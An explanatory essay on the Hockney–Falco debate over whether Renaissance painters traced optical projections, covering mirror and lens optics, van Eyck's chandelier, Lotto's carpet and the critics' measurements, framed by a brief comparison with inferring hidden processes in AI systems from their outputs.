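# Inferring a hidden method from its results: the Hockney–Falco debate and AI systems

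## The claim about the painters and the optics behind it

The Hockney–Falco thesis holds that some European painters, beginning around 1430 with Jan van Eyck and Robert Campin in Flanders, used mirrors or lenses to project an image of a real scene onto the panel or canvas, and then traced parts of it. The British painter David Hockney and the American physicist Charles Falco argued for it from 2000 onwards. No known text from that time describes a painter working this way, and Hockney and Falco took their evidence mostly from the finished pictures. Most of the specialists who published on the claim rejected it. Hockney died in June 2026, aged 88. *David Hockney, an artist of brio and versatility* (Holman, 2026) called him probably the most famous artist in the world, which helps to explain why the argument spread so far outside art history.

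The dispute raises a general question that also applies to AI systems, which is when a result can reveal a process that nobody disclosed. If a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) gives the right answer to a sum, an observer cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model calculated it or had memorised it. The company running the service may also have used a calculator without saying so. Behavioural evidence comes only from a system's inputs and outputs, which for a painting means the picture as anyone can see it. Internal evidence comes from a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or activations (the values it computes as it runs), or, in a painting, from physical traces of how someone made it, such as pinpricks or drawing beneath the paint.

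The parallel between old paintings and AI models is a proposal that needs testing case by case. It is already weak in one respect, because van Eyck can't paint another chandelier for researchers to study, while anyone with access to a model can ask it thousands more questions.

### How the claim arose

Early in 1999 Hockney went to an exhibition of portraits by the French artist Jean-Auguste-Dominique Ingres (1780–1867) at the National Gallery in London, where the pencil drawings puzzled him. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Hockney recalled that they were small and "uncannily accurate", that the sitters were strangers to Ingres, and that Ingres had finished most of the drawings within a day. *Optical Magic*, Phillips's review of Hockney's later book, says Hockney also noticed that Ingres observed the heads meticulously but drew the clothed bodies in a kind of shorthand. The unhesitating lines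 reminded Hockney of drawings by Andy Warhol, who traced his from projected photographs.

Hockney guessed that Ingres had used a camera lucida, a small prism on a stalk that dates from 1806. An artist looking down through the prism sees the sitter superimposed on the drawing paper, but no image is projected onto the paper itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Artistic Fact or Optical Delusion?* (2001), Hockney practised with one for six months, until he could mark the key points of a face in two minutes. He then put the instrument aside and drew for another two hours by eye. He assumed the same combination of a few optical marks and a great deal of ordinary drawing in his later claims about the Renaissance.

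The argument about Ingres has held up best, and the art historian James Elkins found it the most convincing part of Hockney's case. Elkins (2009), in *Art and Optics*, lists some of the signs of a camera lucida tracing. The lines lack the back-and-forth marks of an artist searching for a contour, and the shadows look like paint-by-number patches that do not touch the outlines around them. He also found measurable flaws in a drapery pattern that Hockney had called perfect, and supposed that Ingres had drawn those parts without the instrument. At a conference in New York in December 2001, a curator from the Metropolitan Museum said that small marks on some of the drawings made it probable that Ingres sometimes used a lens. The claim about Ingres has much more to start from than a claim about 1430, because the instrument existed, he could have bought one, and there was something physical to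 examine.

Hockney looked for the same quality in older pictures by pinning colour photocopies of about 500 paintings along a wall of his studio. Carrell's *Mirror Images* (2002) describes a 70-foot time line running from Byzantine icons of around 1150 to Cézanne and van Gogh, with northern Europe along the top and southern Europe along the bottom. Hockney saw an abrupt change around Bruges in about 1430. The Believer's *David Hockney’s Handwritten Fax-Screed* adds that curved mirrors appear in the backgrounds of several pictures from the same time. Sorting pictures this way is useful for finding a hypothesis but tests it poorly, because the person sorting them already had a cause in mind. Other things also changed in Flanders at that time, including the well-documented arrival of oil paint, which gives painters much finer control over edges and shading.

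On 31 January 2000 *The New Yorker* ran an article by Lawrence Weschler about Hockney's idea. Falco says in *Acknowledgements* that a friend with whom he had curated an exhibition of motorcycles showed him the article and put him in touch with Weschler, who arranged a meeting. Falco saw the wall that March. He changed the emphasis of the argument in a way that matters for the whole dispute. Hockney had started from the pictures' accuracy, which seemed too great for the unaided eye. Falco thought the distortions would be stronger evidence, because a lens makes particular errors that can be calculated. They published their first joint paper, *Optical Insights into Renaissance Art*, in July 2000, and Hockney's book *Secret Knowledge* followed in the autumn of 2001.

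The dates were still a problem for the claim, because the earliest known description of a dark chamber with a lens is from 1550, more than a century after van Eyck's portraits. Falco happened to mention that a concave mirror also projects images. Hockney tried it with a shaving mirror in a darkened room and projected an image of the folds of his assistant's shirt onto the wall. Painters in Flanders could therefore have projected images as early as the 1420s without a lens, provided that someone there owned a good enough mirror and knew what it could do.

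### How a pinhole, a lens and a mirror project an image

The simplest projector is a *camera obscura* (Latin for "dark room"), a dark room with a small hole in one wall. Every point of a sunlit scene outside scatters light in all directions, but the hole admits only a narrow beam from each point, which travels straight to the opposite wall. Light from a sitter's hat slants down through the hole and lands low, while light from the shoes slants up and lands high, so the picture is upside down. Left and right are swapped in the same way. Near and far objects come out about equally sharp, but a hole small enough to give a sharp picture lets in very little light, and a bigger hole blurs the picture by spreading each point into a patch.

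A convex lens gets round this. It sits in a wider opening, collects much more light from each point of the scene, and bends the rays so that they meet again at a single point on the other side. The price is that they meet at one distance only. The thin-lens equation gives that distance:

1/f = 1/d_subject + 1/d_image

Here d_subject is the distance from the lens to the object and d_image the distance from the lens to the sharp image. The focal length, f, is the distance at which the lens gathers light from something very far away, such as the sun. The magnification, M, is the size of the projected image divided by the size of the real object. A ray through the middle of the lens goes straight on, so object and image fill the same angle as seen from there, and their sizes are in proportion to their distances:

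M = d_image / d_subject

Both equations also hold for a concave mirror, which curves inward. It reflects the rays so that they meet on the same side as the sitter. The sitter is out in the sun, and the painter works in a darkened space behind a small opening. The mirror faces the sitter through the opening, and the canvas stands beside the opening, facing the mirror.

Hockney and Falco (2003), in *Optics at the Dawn of the Renaissance*, point out that a mirror, unlike a lens, lets a painter trace an image that keeps the sitter's left and right. When a painter traces the image from a lens on an opaque canvas and then turns the canvas the right way up, left and right are swapped, so a right-handed drinker becomes left-handed. Reflection in the mirror swaps them back.

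Seeing an image in a curved mirror is much easier than projecting one. David Stork, the thesis's most persistent critic, illustrates this with a teaspoon in Diatrope's *Hockney theory*, a long set of questions and answers. Anyone who looks into the bowl of a shiny spoon sees their face upside down, because the reflected rays form an image in the air that the eye can see directly. A sheet of paper held up to the spoon shows nothing recognisable. Projecting an image onto paper or canvas requires a more accurately shaped mirror, strong light on the subject and the right distances. A medieval remark about images seen in mirrors is therefore weak evidence that anyone had projected one onto a panel.

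Then there is depth of field, the range of distances that appears acceptably sharp at one setting of a lens or mirror. If a point on the subject lies slightly behind the plane of focus, its image forms slightly in front of the canvas, and the light reaches the canvas as a small disc. The image shifts by roughly M² times the shift in the subject. At a hundredth of life size the effect almost vanishes. At half life size it is a quarter of the original shift, which is plenty to cause visible blur. For close work of this kind a good approximation is:

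depth of field ≈ 2Nc(1 + M)/M²

where N is the focal length divided by the width of the lens or mirror, and c is the widest blur that the painter will put up with.

Falco (2007), in *Computer Vision and Art*, holds that a simple concave metal mirror with a focal length of about 50 cm could produce every optical feature that he and Hockney had identified. Take such a mirror, 2.5 cm across, and a painter who accepts a blur half a millimetre wide on the canvas. The equations then give these figures:

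| Magnification | Mirror to subject | Mirror to canvas | Depth of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (life size) | 100 cm | 100 cm | 4 cm |
| 0.5 | 150 cm | 75 cm | 12 cm |
| 0.25 | 250 cm | 62.5 cm | 40 cm |
| 0.16 | 362.5 cm | 58 cm | 91 cm |

A painter projecting an image at half life size could keep a face in focus from nose to ear, but not a table from front to back. Ordinary photographs rarely have such a shallow depth of field because their magnification is much lower. A woman 1.6 m tall, for example, is about 2 cm high on film, a magnification of roughly 0.012.

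A narrower mirror extends the depth of field, but the light falls with the square of the width. An opening 5 mm wide passes one twenty-fifth as much light as one 2.5 cm wide. In the University of Arizona's *Technical and Historical Support for, and Objections to, Our Thesis*, Falco calculates that a depth of field of about 40 cm at a magnification of 0.56 would need a lens less than 5 mm across, and that the image would then be too dim to see.

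So the painter has to refocus by moving the mirror, the lens or the canvas. Refocusing on a deeper part of the scene makes the image slightly smaller and shifts the vanishing point, where lines that are parallel in the scene meet when extended in the picture. If the painter traces one part before refocusing and another after, the two will not quite join. Such a break is a by-product, an unintended feature that a process leaves in its output. Hockney and Falco believe they found such breaks in a carpet painted by the Venetian Lorenzo Lotto, and much of their case rests on them.

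### Tracing, influence and composites

The thesis contains more than one claim, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. The direct tracing claim is that painters projected an image onto the panel or canvas and traced parts of it. The indirect influence claim is that painters saw projected images and imitated their look without tracing them. Falco's statement of the thesis, in the University of Arizona's *Art Optics*, includes both. According to Falco, Hockney became more interested in influence once he felt that the case for tracing was complete. The usual labels don't reliably distinguish the claims, because Stork uses "strong" for the influence claim, while the historian Christoph Lüthy uses it for tracing.

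The tracing and influence claims need different evidence. Tracing, if it happened, should have left measurable geometry in the paintings. Influence might have left only a style, which later painters could have learned from other painters without ever seeing a projection. Stork concedes that the influence claim may be true but doubts that anyone can settle it, because no document shows that anyone in the 1420s had seen an image projected onto a screen by a mirror or lens. Almost all the technical argument has therefore been about tracing.

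In its official form, the tracing claim covers only "certain elements in certain paintings". Hockney and Falco describe the pictures as composites in which the artist traced some portions of the projected image, marked just enough of others to fix their perspective, and altered or ignored the rest. Falco rejects the idea that any of these paintings consists of slavish tracings. This is a believable account of how a working artist would use a tool, and it fits what Hockney himself did with the camera lucida.

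It also makes the claim hard to test. Stork objects that nobody has given an independent way of telling the traced passages from the others. A passage that fits the optics counts as traced, and one that does not is attributed to the artist's judgement. He accuses Hockney and Falco of retreating to this position over van Eyck's chandelier. The objection is fair, but it does not defeat every version of the claim. A prediction made in advance about which passage the painter traced, and what error the lens should have left there, can fail, so it is worth much more than a composite explanation offered after the measurement.

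### The critics and the non-optical methods

Stork was chief scientist at Ricoh Innovations, a research company in California, and worked on pattern recognition. Antonio Criminisi of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, an expert in computer image analysis, studied the chandelier with him. Christopher Tyler, of the Smith-Kettlewell Eye Research Institute in San Francisco, examined the perspective of Lotto's carpet. Sara Schechner, curator of historical scientific instruments at Harvard, contributed most to the historical criticism. She judged the surviving mirrors of the period too crude for the method Hockney and Falco proposed.

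Opinion was more open at first. Landi, in *Hockney's Optics*, recalls that the art historians interviewed about the theory for *ARTnews* in 2001 were about evenly split. Martin Kemp, an Oxford historian of art and science who had exchanged long faxes with Hockney, told *Nature* that year, in *Through a looking glass*, that Falco's contribution was supportive but "not proof in the strictest sense". He later wrote that van Eyck and Campin probably did not use projected images directly at any stage. Historians of science who met in Ghent in 2003 were mostly negative about the theory as applied to the fifteenth century. Hertzmann (2023), in *Notes on the Hockney-Falco Thesis, and “Tim’s Vermeer”*, summarized the view of the art historians he had read as being that the thesis could be true in some cases but is unverifiable at best without primary evidence.

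Audiences were easier to persuade in either direction. Science News' *Reflections on Art* describes two talks at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, about a year apart. After the first, by Falco's count, 97 of 100 listeners said they were convinced. After the second, Stork asked a similar-sized audience who would vote to convict, and nobody raised a hand. The votes are weak evidence about Renaissance painters, but they suggest how convincing a fit between a picture and a set of equations can look to people who have not yet heard the alternatives.

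The alternatives are ordinary workshop methods. One is a trained eye, developed through years of practice at judging proportions and correcting mistakes. A painter who knows linear perspective can also pick a vanishing point and rule the receding lines towards it. WebExhibits' *Western painting of the past 600 years* reported in 2001 that most art historians credited mathematical perspective with much of what Hockney credited to optics. Another method is to lay a grid over the original and copy the contents of each square into a larger or smaller one, which breaks a hard drawing into small, easy ones. To enlarge a drawing, an artist can also use a reducing compass, which has two crossed legs with points at both ends. The artist measures with one end and marks with the other, where the gap between the points is always the same multiple of the gap being measured. Stork says that the Romans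 already had this tool.

These rival explanations also have to fit the historical dates. Stork at first suggested that van Eyck might have enlarged a portrait drawing with a pantograph, a linkage of rods that copies a drawing at a different scale. He withdrew the suggestion when he learned that the earliest documented use of a pantograph dates from about 1603.

All these methods can produce an accurate picture, so accuracy alone does not show that a painter used a mirror. Falco answers that a painter's ability to work without optics proves nothing about whether he used them. He readily accepts that van Eyck painted the lifelike small dog in the Arnolfini portrait without a projection, since the dog would never have kept still for one. Stork replies that ability must count for something when all the evidence is weighed, and that Hockney would certainly have cited a lack of ability if he had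 found it. Falco is right that skill does not refute tracing, but Hockney originally inferred the use of optics from accuracy he thought too great to achieve by eye, and every painter who reaches the same accuracy freehand weakens that inference. Stork says that he has never disproved the tracing claim, only the claim that it had been proved. He puts the burden on Hockney and Falco to show that the older methods could not have produced the same results, or were far less likely to.

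## Precision as evidence: van Eyck's chandelier

The two sides have argued about accuracy most closely over the chandelier in van Eyck's *Arnolfini Portrait* of 1434. The painting, now in the National Gallery in London, shows a merchant and his wife in a room with a convex mirror on the wall behind them and a six-armed metal chandelier above. The panel measures only 82 by 60 cm, and Falco puts the chandelier at about 12 by 17 cm. Hockney thought the chandelier was too accurate to have been painted by eye.

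A chandelier suits this argument because its maker presumably meant the six arms to match. If they did match, any difference between the painted arms, after allowing for perspective, is the painter's error. Someone tracing should make smaller errors than someone working by eye. The argument's weak point is that nobody can check how well the arms matched, because nobody has the chandelier.

The chandelier is also a test of almost nothing but accuracy. Hockney and Falco assumed that a real candle flame was 3.9 cm high and compared it with the painted one, which gave a magnification of 0.16 and a chandelier 96.7 cm across. The assumed height hardly matters, since a taller flame would enlarge every length in proportion without changing the angles or percentages. They estimated that the depth of field at that magnification was more than a metre, so van Eyck could have projected the entire chandelier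 without refocusing. It should therefore contain no breaks like the ones they describe in Lotto's carpet.

### The mirror on the back wall

Before the debate turned to the chandelier, Hockney and Falco wrote online, for a 2001 symposium in New York, that van Eyck had placed a convex mirror at the centre of the picture, "the very mirror which, turned around, he may well have used" to construct the image. Stork, Collins and colleagues quote this statement in *Did Early Renaissance Painters Trace Optically Projected Images?* and point out that it refers to the whole picture and doesn't suggest that van Eyck traced only a small part.

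In principle, the convex mirror in the painting could be turned round to serve as a concave one, and Stork asked whether it would have had the right focal length. The focal length of a curved mirror is half its radius of curvature, which he could estimate from how much the painted mirror shrinks the couple's reflection. He then estimated the focal length a projector would have needed from the likely size of the people and the room. Stanford Magazine's *Masters of Deception?* (2003) gives his results as about 12 cm for the painted mirror and almost 60 cm for the projector. Stork's own account, *Jan van Eyck, Portrait of Giovanni (?) Arnolfini and his wife*, gives 18 cm and 68 cm. These figures are rough, but in both pairs the projector's focal length is about four or five times that of the painted mirror.

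The thin-lens equation shows why that matters. To project an image at a magnification of 0.16, a mirror with a focal length of 68 cm would stand 4.9 m from the subject and 79 cm from the panel. A mirror with a focal length of 18 cm would stand 1.3 m from the subject and 21 cm from the panel. At that distance, it would have to project a sharp image across an angle of more than 120 degrees to cover a panel 82 cm tall, which no simple curved mirror can do.

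There were practical obstacles too. Makers coated the inside of a blown glass sphere with metal, sealed it with black pitch and then cut the mirror out, so anyone who turned one round would have seen pitch. The painted room also has no direct sunlight, which the method needs.

Falco replied that Hockney never meant that particular mirror. According to Smee (2003) in the *Daily Telegraph*, he said Hockney was only showing how simple the equipment could be. That is a reasonable reading of Hockney's book, where he writes that reversing the silvering and turning the mirror round would give a painter all the optical equipment he needed, but a poor reading of the online statement about "the very mirror". Falco (2004), in *Optics and the Old Masters*, added that the mirror could not have projected an image of itself, whatever its focal length. This is true, but it rules out tracing only for the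 small patch where the mirror appears, and van Eyck could have painted that patch separately. The focal length is a better reason to reject the idea that van Eyck used this mirror, and rejecting it doesn't weaken the claim that he used another one.

### Lines and overlays

Hockney and Falco then concentrated on the chandelier. In December 2002 Hockney said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that it "is in perfect perspective". Stork and Duarte (2007), in *Revisiting Computer Image Analysis and Art*, put the audience at 8 million. Hockney also demonstrated the method by tracing the projected image of a similar chandelier, including the ornaments furthest from the arms.

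One can check this with a ruler, using the rules of perspective. Suppose that two arms of a chandelier are identical and hang level. A line joining their tips is horizontal, and so is a line joining any other pair of matching points, such as their lowest points. These lines are all parallel, so in an accurate picture they should meet at one vanishing point when extended. Because they are horizontal, that point should lie at the height of the viewer's eye. A different pair of arms may give a different vanishing point, but at the same height.

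When Stork drew the lines on van Eyck's chandelier, they went off in all directions. Lines drawn through the same two features on each arm should also cross the chandelier's central axis at the same place, but Science News reported that they did not. Martin Kemp, whom the magazine described as a supporter of Hockney's, called the rebuttal "pretty convincing", though he still found the wider theory persuasive.

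Hockney and Falco had a good reply. They photographed a modern six-armed light fixture, drew lines through the tops of its bulb holders, and found that these missed one another by about as much as the lines on van Eyck's chandelier. A camera had certainly projected the image of the fixture, so the test had wrongly rejected a real projection. Extending a short line magnifies any error in it. If two points on the panel are 5 cm apart and one is 1 mm out of place, the line through them will be 1 cm off course after half a metre.

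The light fixture is a fair control for a test that uses only candle holders, but a weaker one for a test that uses several points on each arm. Lines between the candle holders of several pairs of arms are parallel only if the arms are evenly spaced around the centre, so one arm knocked sideways spoils the result. But lines between several matching points on the same two arms stay parallel however the arms are spaced, provided that the arms are alike.

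The perspective of the room as a whole is inconsistent. *The mysterious optical device Jan van Eyck may have used to paint*, an article in The Conversation, credits the mathematician Karl Doehlemann with showing in 1905 that the room's parallel lines lead to a circular zone instead of a single point. Some scholars took such inconsistency as proof that van Eyck used no optics, but Antonio Criminisi (2004), in *Machine Vision*, disagreed. If van Eyck had projected the room one patch at a time, he would have had to move the mirror between patches, and a rotation too slight to notice can shift a vanishing point a long way. This explanation doesn't work for the chandelier, because on Hockney and Falco's own figures a single setting would have covered it.

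Criminisi and Stork (2004), in *Did the great masters use optical projections while painting?*, therefore compared the chandelier's painted arms with each other instead of extending lines. Each arm is roughly flat, and two perspective views of the same flat shape are related by a homography, a transformation that can stretch and tilt the shape but keeps straight lines straight. Four matching points are enough to determine the homography. After it maps one painted arm onto another, the rest of the two outlines should coincide if the real arms were identical and the painting is accurate. Any remaining gap comes from an error in the painting, a difference between the real arms, or both.

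The painted arms did not coincide when aligned. Falco quotes a later article in which Stork put the gap between two of them at roughly 8 cm at the scale of the room, or about 13 mm on the panel. To find out how much of the gap might come from the metalwork, Criminisi and Stork ran the same comparison on photographs of similar surviving chandeliers. The arms in the photographs matched far better, so the two concluded that van Eyck introduced most of the error while making the picture. Criminisi added that it would make little sense to set up an amazing optical device and then settle for imperfect geometry.

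That last step is less secure than the measurement, because it assumes that a painter who had projected the chandelier would also have traced it faithfully. Criminisi himself allowed for artistic choice elsewhere in the picture. He found that the windows reflected in the painted mirror bend in ways that real reflections would not, and thought that van Eyck might have exaggerated the curves to make the mirror seem to bulge. The convex mirror in Robert Campin's Werl Triptych is extremely accurate, but Criminisi did not think that enough to show that Campin had traced it, since talented artists can draw complicated shapes by eye.

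### What Hockney and Falco measured

Hockney and Falco's figures come from different parts of the chandelier. They corrected the picture for perspective to get a plan view, as if seen from directly below, and compared the tops of the six candle holders with the corners of a regular hexagon. The worst was 7° out of place, which they give as 6.6 cm. (On a circle of that size 7° is nearer 5.9 cm, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average that gives more weight to larger errors, was 4.2°. The distances from the centre were much more regular, with no candle holder more than 7.4 mm, or 1.5%, off a perfect circle.

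Hockney and Falco found that the arms of the painted chandelier vary more in angle than in length, and they treated this as a clue. Someone moving or cleaning a real chandelier could easily knock an arm sideways but would be unlikely to make it longer or shorter, so a faithful tracing of a slightly battered chandelier should show the same pattern. This is the best part of their argument because it predicts a particular kind of error, rather than relying only on the painting's accuracy.

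Hockney and Falco also corrected each arm for perspective separately, flipped the three on the right, and overlaid all six. The main arcs agreed to within 1.5% in length and 5% in width. The lowest points of five arcs fitted the same hexagon as the candle holders. The sixth, on the arm pointing to the viewer's right, was too low by nearly the full width of the arm. They attributed this to an artistic choice, possibly to accentuate some feature. That may be right, but they offer no independent evidence for it, and a painter working by eye could have got the arm wrong.

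The summary of the results slightly understates the deviations. It gives the angles as within 4° of a perfect hexagon, although the largest deviation is 7°, and the arcs as identical to within about 2% in length, width and shape, although the widths vary by up to 5%. Falco repeated the summary's figures in his 2004 letter.

A larger problem is the perspective correction. Criminisi complained that Hockney and Falco never explained how they made it, what they assumed or which transformation they used. Anyone turning a flat picture into a plan view has to choose a viewpoint, and can choose one that makes the fit look better. With a completely free choice of homography, four of the six candle holders would land exactly on the corners of a hexagon in almost any painting, so only the other two would provide any evidence of accuracy. Hockney and Falco's correction may have been much more restricted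 than that, but nobody can judge how impressive the fit is without knowing how restricted it was.

The correction also affects the size of the errors. Falco says the largest gap between the painted chandelier and a perfectly symmetrical one laid over it is only about 2 mm on the panel. A sideways shift of 6.6 cm in the room would come to about 1 cm on the panel, so both figures can be right only if most of the shift runs towards or away from the viewer. Such a shift barely shows from the painting's viewpoint, which is only slightly below the chandelier. A slip of a millimetre or two with the brush can therefore become several centimetres in the plan view. Hockney and Falco's bent arm might be only a slip of this kind, and the same effect may account for some of Stork's 8 cm.

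### How regular was the real chandelier?

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Stork and Criminisi compared whole arms, including the crockets, which are small ornaments that stick out above and below. Hockney and Falco compared the bare arcs and the candle holders. They argued that a metalworker would have soldered or riveted the crockets on one at a time, so their positions would vary from arm to arm and could not be used as evidence about perspective. Falco accused Stork of basing his whole analysis on the parts least likely to be symmetrical.

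Falco also had a fair objection to the chandelier that Stork had used to show that the line test works. It was a small modern reproduction with four arms and simpler ornament, so it was easier to make symmetrical than a large six-armed original. Even so, he noted, Stork's lines did not quite meet.

The critics then looked for better examples. Stork and colleagues say that Stork and Criminisi examined a modern casting of a fifteenth-century chandelier, large Renaissance chandeliers and a prayer-book holder, mostly by calculating dimensions from photographs and in one case with a tape measure. All were far more symmetrical than the lost chandelier must have been if van Eyck traced all of it accurately. Specialists in dinanderie, the decorative metalwork of the period, told them that workshops cast the arms of such a chandelier from a single mould and never soldered the ornaments on.

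Falco replied in 2007 that Stork had wrongly assumed a perfectly symmetrical chandelier, and that even machine-made ones on sale today can be as uneven as van Eyck's without looking defective. Stork and Duarte denied assuming this and said the measurements showed only that real chandeliers were much more symmetrical than the tracing claim required. The critics have the better evidence on this point, because chandeliers from the right period and craft are a better guide than modern ones, and because Hockney and Falco inferred the soldering from looking at the painting. The sample is small, though, and this particular chandelier could have been damaged before van Eyck saw it.

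If the single-mould account is right, the real chandelier's crockets and arcs would both have matched from arm to arm. The painted crockets don't match, so van Eyck did not trace them accurately, but in Hockney and Falco's measurements the painted arcs roughly do. He could have produced this result by tracing the arcs and adding the ornaments by eye, or by painting everything by eye and taking more trouble over the arcs. The casting evidence is therefore strong against a tracing of the complete chandelier, but it is little help in deciding whether he traced the arcs.

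The infrared evidence is also inconclusive. Infrared images show a great deal of underdrawing and revision in the rest of the painting, but Smee reports that the chandelier has none. This is surprising on either account, since we would expect a freehand painter to draw such a complicated object first and a tracer to leave traced lines, unless he traced in paint. Stanford Magazine reports that Stork found all the brushstrokes visible in the infrared images ran the right way up, whereas the projected image would have been upside down. A painter could have marked a few points on the upside-down panel and then turned it round to paint, so this too rules out only the more literal kind of tracing.

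### Nicholas Williams paints a chandelier

Hockney and Falco wrote that if van Eyck had painted the chandelier only by observation, the candle holders should show "large deviations" from a hexagon. Their inference depends on how large such deviations usually are, which they did not measure. Stork tried to find out by asking Nicholas Williams, a British realist painter, to paint a chandelier by eye.

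Smee's July 2003 article mentions one painting that Stork judged to be in perfect perspective, but its chandelier was simpler than van Eyck's. Stork and colleagues, including Williams himself, later reported two complex chandeliers. They say Williams used no projections, rulers or other tools and achieved better perspective than van Eyck, even when they considered only the arms.

Falco had several objections. Williams knows the laws of geometric perspective and, like everyone today, has seen countless photographs, whereas van Eyck worked before anyone had developed those laws. Williams's chandelier was less ornate. His picture was also much larger, which makes accuracy easier. The measurements of van Eyck's chandelier support this last objection. An error of 7.4 mm at life size is only about 1.2 mm on his panel, so a painter working at three times the size could be out by more than 3 mm and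 have the same percentage error.

The objection about photographs is harder to assess. Stork and colleagues answer that Renaissance workshops picked talented children and trained them for years in drawing from life and copying, which few modern painters can match. Both differences are real, but they bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the size of each effect is unknown. Williams also painted his chandeliers for Stork's research, and a painter who expects someone to check the perspective may take unusual care over it.

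Falco also held, as he did about the dog, that skill does not rule out a tool. He and David Graves had already called the question of talent "a logical red herring" on WebExhibits. Stork and Duarte agreed, but added that an artist's ability to get an effect with optics doesn't show that he used them either. Talent does bear on the prediction of large deviations, because if good painters routinely place candle holders within a few degrees, the fit to a hexagon is about as likely without a mirror as with one.

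Williams's pictures show that a modern painter working on a larger scale can paint a chandelier this well by eye, but they can't show how often painters manage it. Finding that out would require a dozen painters to paint the same chandelier at van Eyck's size, some with a concave mirror and some without, and someone who didn't know who had used a mirror to measure the results. The pattern of errors would be the most useful result. If the painters with mirrors produced even lengths and uneven angles from a battered chandelier, and the others produced errors of every kind, Hockney and Falco's clue would be good evidence that a painter had used a mirror.

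### Four versions of the claim

Stork and colleagues complain that the claim kept changing as critics answered it. They list these versions, in order:

1. Van Eyck traced the full image, using the convex mirror shown in the painting.
2. He traced just the full chandelier, which was nearly symmetrical, using some other, concave mirror.
3. He traced the full chandelier, but the real one was asymmetrical because of its soldered ornaments.
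4. He traced only the main arms and added the ornaments by eye.

They argue that scientists normally refine a claim because they have better measurements, whereas Hockney and Falco gave up each version only after someone rebutted it. They also ask why van Eyck would have traced the tiny, half-hidden arms at the back and not the prominent ornaments on the left, which Hockney traced when he demonstrated the method on television.

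Falco says that Stork misstated the claim. According to Falco, he and Hockney never said the chandelier was perfectly symmetrical, and they had shown that it deviates from symmetry by about as much as a handmade object should. James Elkins, writing on WebExhibits about the 2001 symposium, agreed with Falco that Stork had not read Hockney's book carefully enough.

The dates partly support Falco. In Stork's account, the retreat to the arms came after he and Criminisi had measured real chandeliers, work they published in 2004. But Hockney and Falco's paper of October 2003 already contains both the soldered ornaments and the comparison of bare arcs, so the third version and much of the fourth appeared together. Falco also says that Stork had known of this evidence since at least October 2002. If so, Falco was already relying on selected parts of the chandelier two months before Hockney told television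 viewers that the whole chandelier was in perfect perspective. Some of the apparent retreat may therefore have been Hockney and Falco making different claims.

Hockney argued in his book that the chandelier must be a projection because van Eyck shows it head-on, not from below. Christopher Tyler pointed out that the front arms are plainly higher in the picture than the back ones, which means the viewer is looking up at it. In their joint paper, Hockney and Falco also treat it as seen from below.

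Even so, Hockney and Falco did weaken their claim. They first held that van Eyck traced the whole chandelier, which made a definite prediction about every crocket, and the prediction failed. Their final claim covers only the arms, so it predicts much less, and they settled on the arms after studying the picture. Stork and Duarte object that Falco denies any slavish tracing while quoting precisions that only slavish tracing would give. Their objection seems right for the arcs, because agreement to within 1.5% is evidence of tracing only if van Eyck followed the image closely there.

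When Smee asked Hockney whether the thesis would collapse if he was wrong about van Eyck, Hockney said no, because "To see the optical projection is to use it," which is the indirect influence claim.

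## By-products as evidence: carpet, bench and candlelight

A specific flaw in a painting can be better evidence of how it was made than precision. A painter would want an accurate chandelier whether working by eye or tracing a projection, so accuracy does little to distinguish the two methods. Neither kind of painter would want a carpet pattern that changes scale abruptly halfway across a table. If a mirror or lens forced the painter to refocus at that depth, optics can explain the fault and even predict its size. A painter working by eye would have no particular reason to make that mistake there.

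The flaw has to be specific. Stork and colleagues point out that perspective errors were almost universal before 1430, when nobody thinks painters were tracing projections, so an error in a later picture needs no new explanation. The only pattern they would accept as plausible evidence is accurate perspective within zones about 30 cm across, with errors where the zones meet. Hockney and Falco estimated that a simple mirror or lens gives a usable image about that wide. A break should also run through everything at the same depth, because refocusing changes the whole image.

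Christoph Lüthy, whom Diatrope quotes, reported a more basic objection from historians at the 2003 meeting in Ghent, who found it "viciously circular" to treat both precision and aberrations as signs of a mirror. The reasoning would be circular if any accurate passage and any faulty one counted equally in favour of optics, but not if a prediction specified where the picture should be accurate and where it should contain errors. Hockney and Falco came closest to such a prediction with a carpet.

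### The calculation for Lotto's carpet

Lorenzo Lotto's *Husband and Wife*, in the Hermitage in St Petersburg, shows a couple at a table covered with a Turkish carpet. Falco dates the painting to 1523–24, as Stork did in an early commentary, but Stork's later papers give about 1543. The geometry doesn't depend on the date. Hockney and Falco called the picture their "Rosetta Stone". They argue that Lotto projected the carpet's central octagonal motif, which is edged with small triangles, and traced it in three zones, refocusing twice as he worked towards the back.

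Hockney and Falco first estimated the painting's scale by comparing the painted woman's shoulders with those of real women, which gave a magnification of about 0.56. At that scale, one triangle of the carpet's pattern would be 3.63 cm long on the real carpet. The pattern first changes character four or five triangles in, so they took the depth of field to be 16 ± 1.5 cm.

They then had to assume how far the lens or mirror stood from the front of the carpet, and chose 175 ± 25 cm. Combining the two equations for a lens gives the focal length:

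f = d_subject × M / (1 + M) = 175 × 0.56 / 1.56 ≈ 62.8 cm

After the first refocusing, the sharp part of the carpet starts 16 cm further away, at 191 cm. The magnification there is f / (191 − f), or about 0.49, which is 12.5% lower than at the front (Hockney and Falco give 12.6%). At this lower magnification the depth of field is about 20 cm, so the last zone begins about 36 cm into the pattern. The magnification then drops by another 13.5%, to about 0.42.

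Hockney and Falco measured the changes in the painting by fitting sections of a regular octagon, corrected for perspective, to each zone. They found drops of 13.1% and 13.3%. Falco later said that the carpet and the optics agreed to within ±0.5%.

That figure is the gap between the calculated and measured values, in percentage points. The calculation itself has an uncertainty of about ±1.5 points, so the match is three times closer than the method can guarantee, and some of it must be luck. The assumed distance accounts for much of the uncertainty:

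| Assumed distance to carpet | Focal length | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 cm | 53.8 cm | −14.3% | −15.5% |
| 175 cm | 62.8 cm | −12.5% | −13.5% |
| 200 cm | 71.8 cm | −11.1% | −11.9% |
| *Measured in the painting* | | −13.1% | −13.3% |

All three distances are reasonable for a painter's studio, and the middle one fits best. Stork reports in *Lotto's "Husband and wife," van Eyck's "Portrait of Arnolfini and his wife"* that Hockney and Falco had earlier given the focal length as 54 cm. That focal length implies a distance of about 150 cm, where the second change is more than two points too large. Stork adds that anyone can calculate a focal length for a realistic picture with enough objects in it, even if the painter never used optics.

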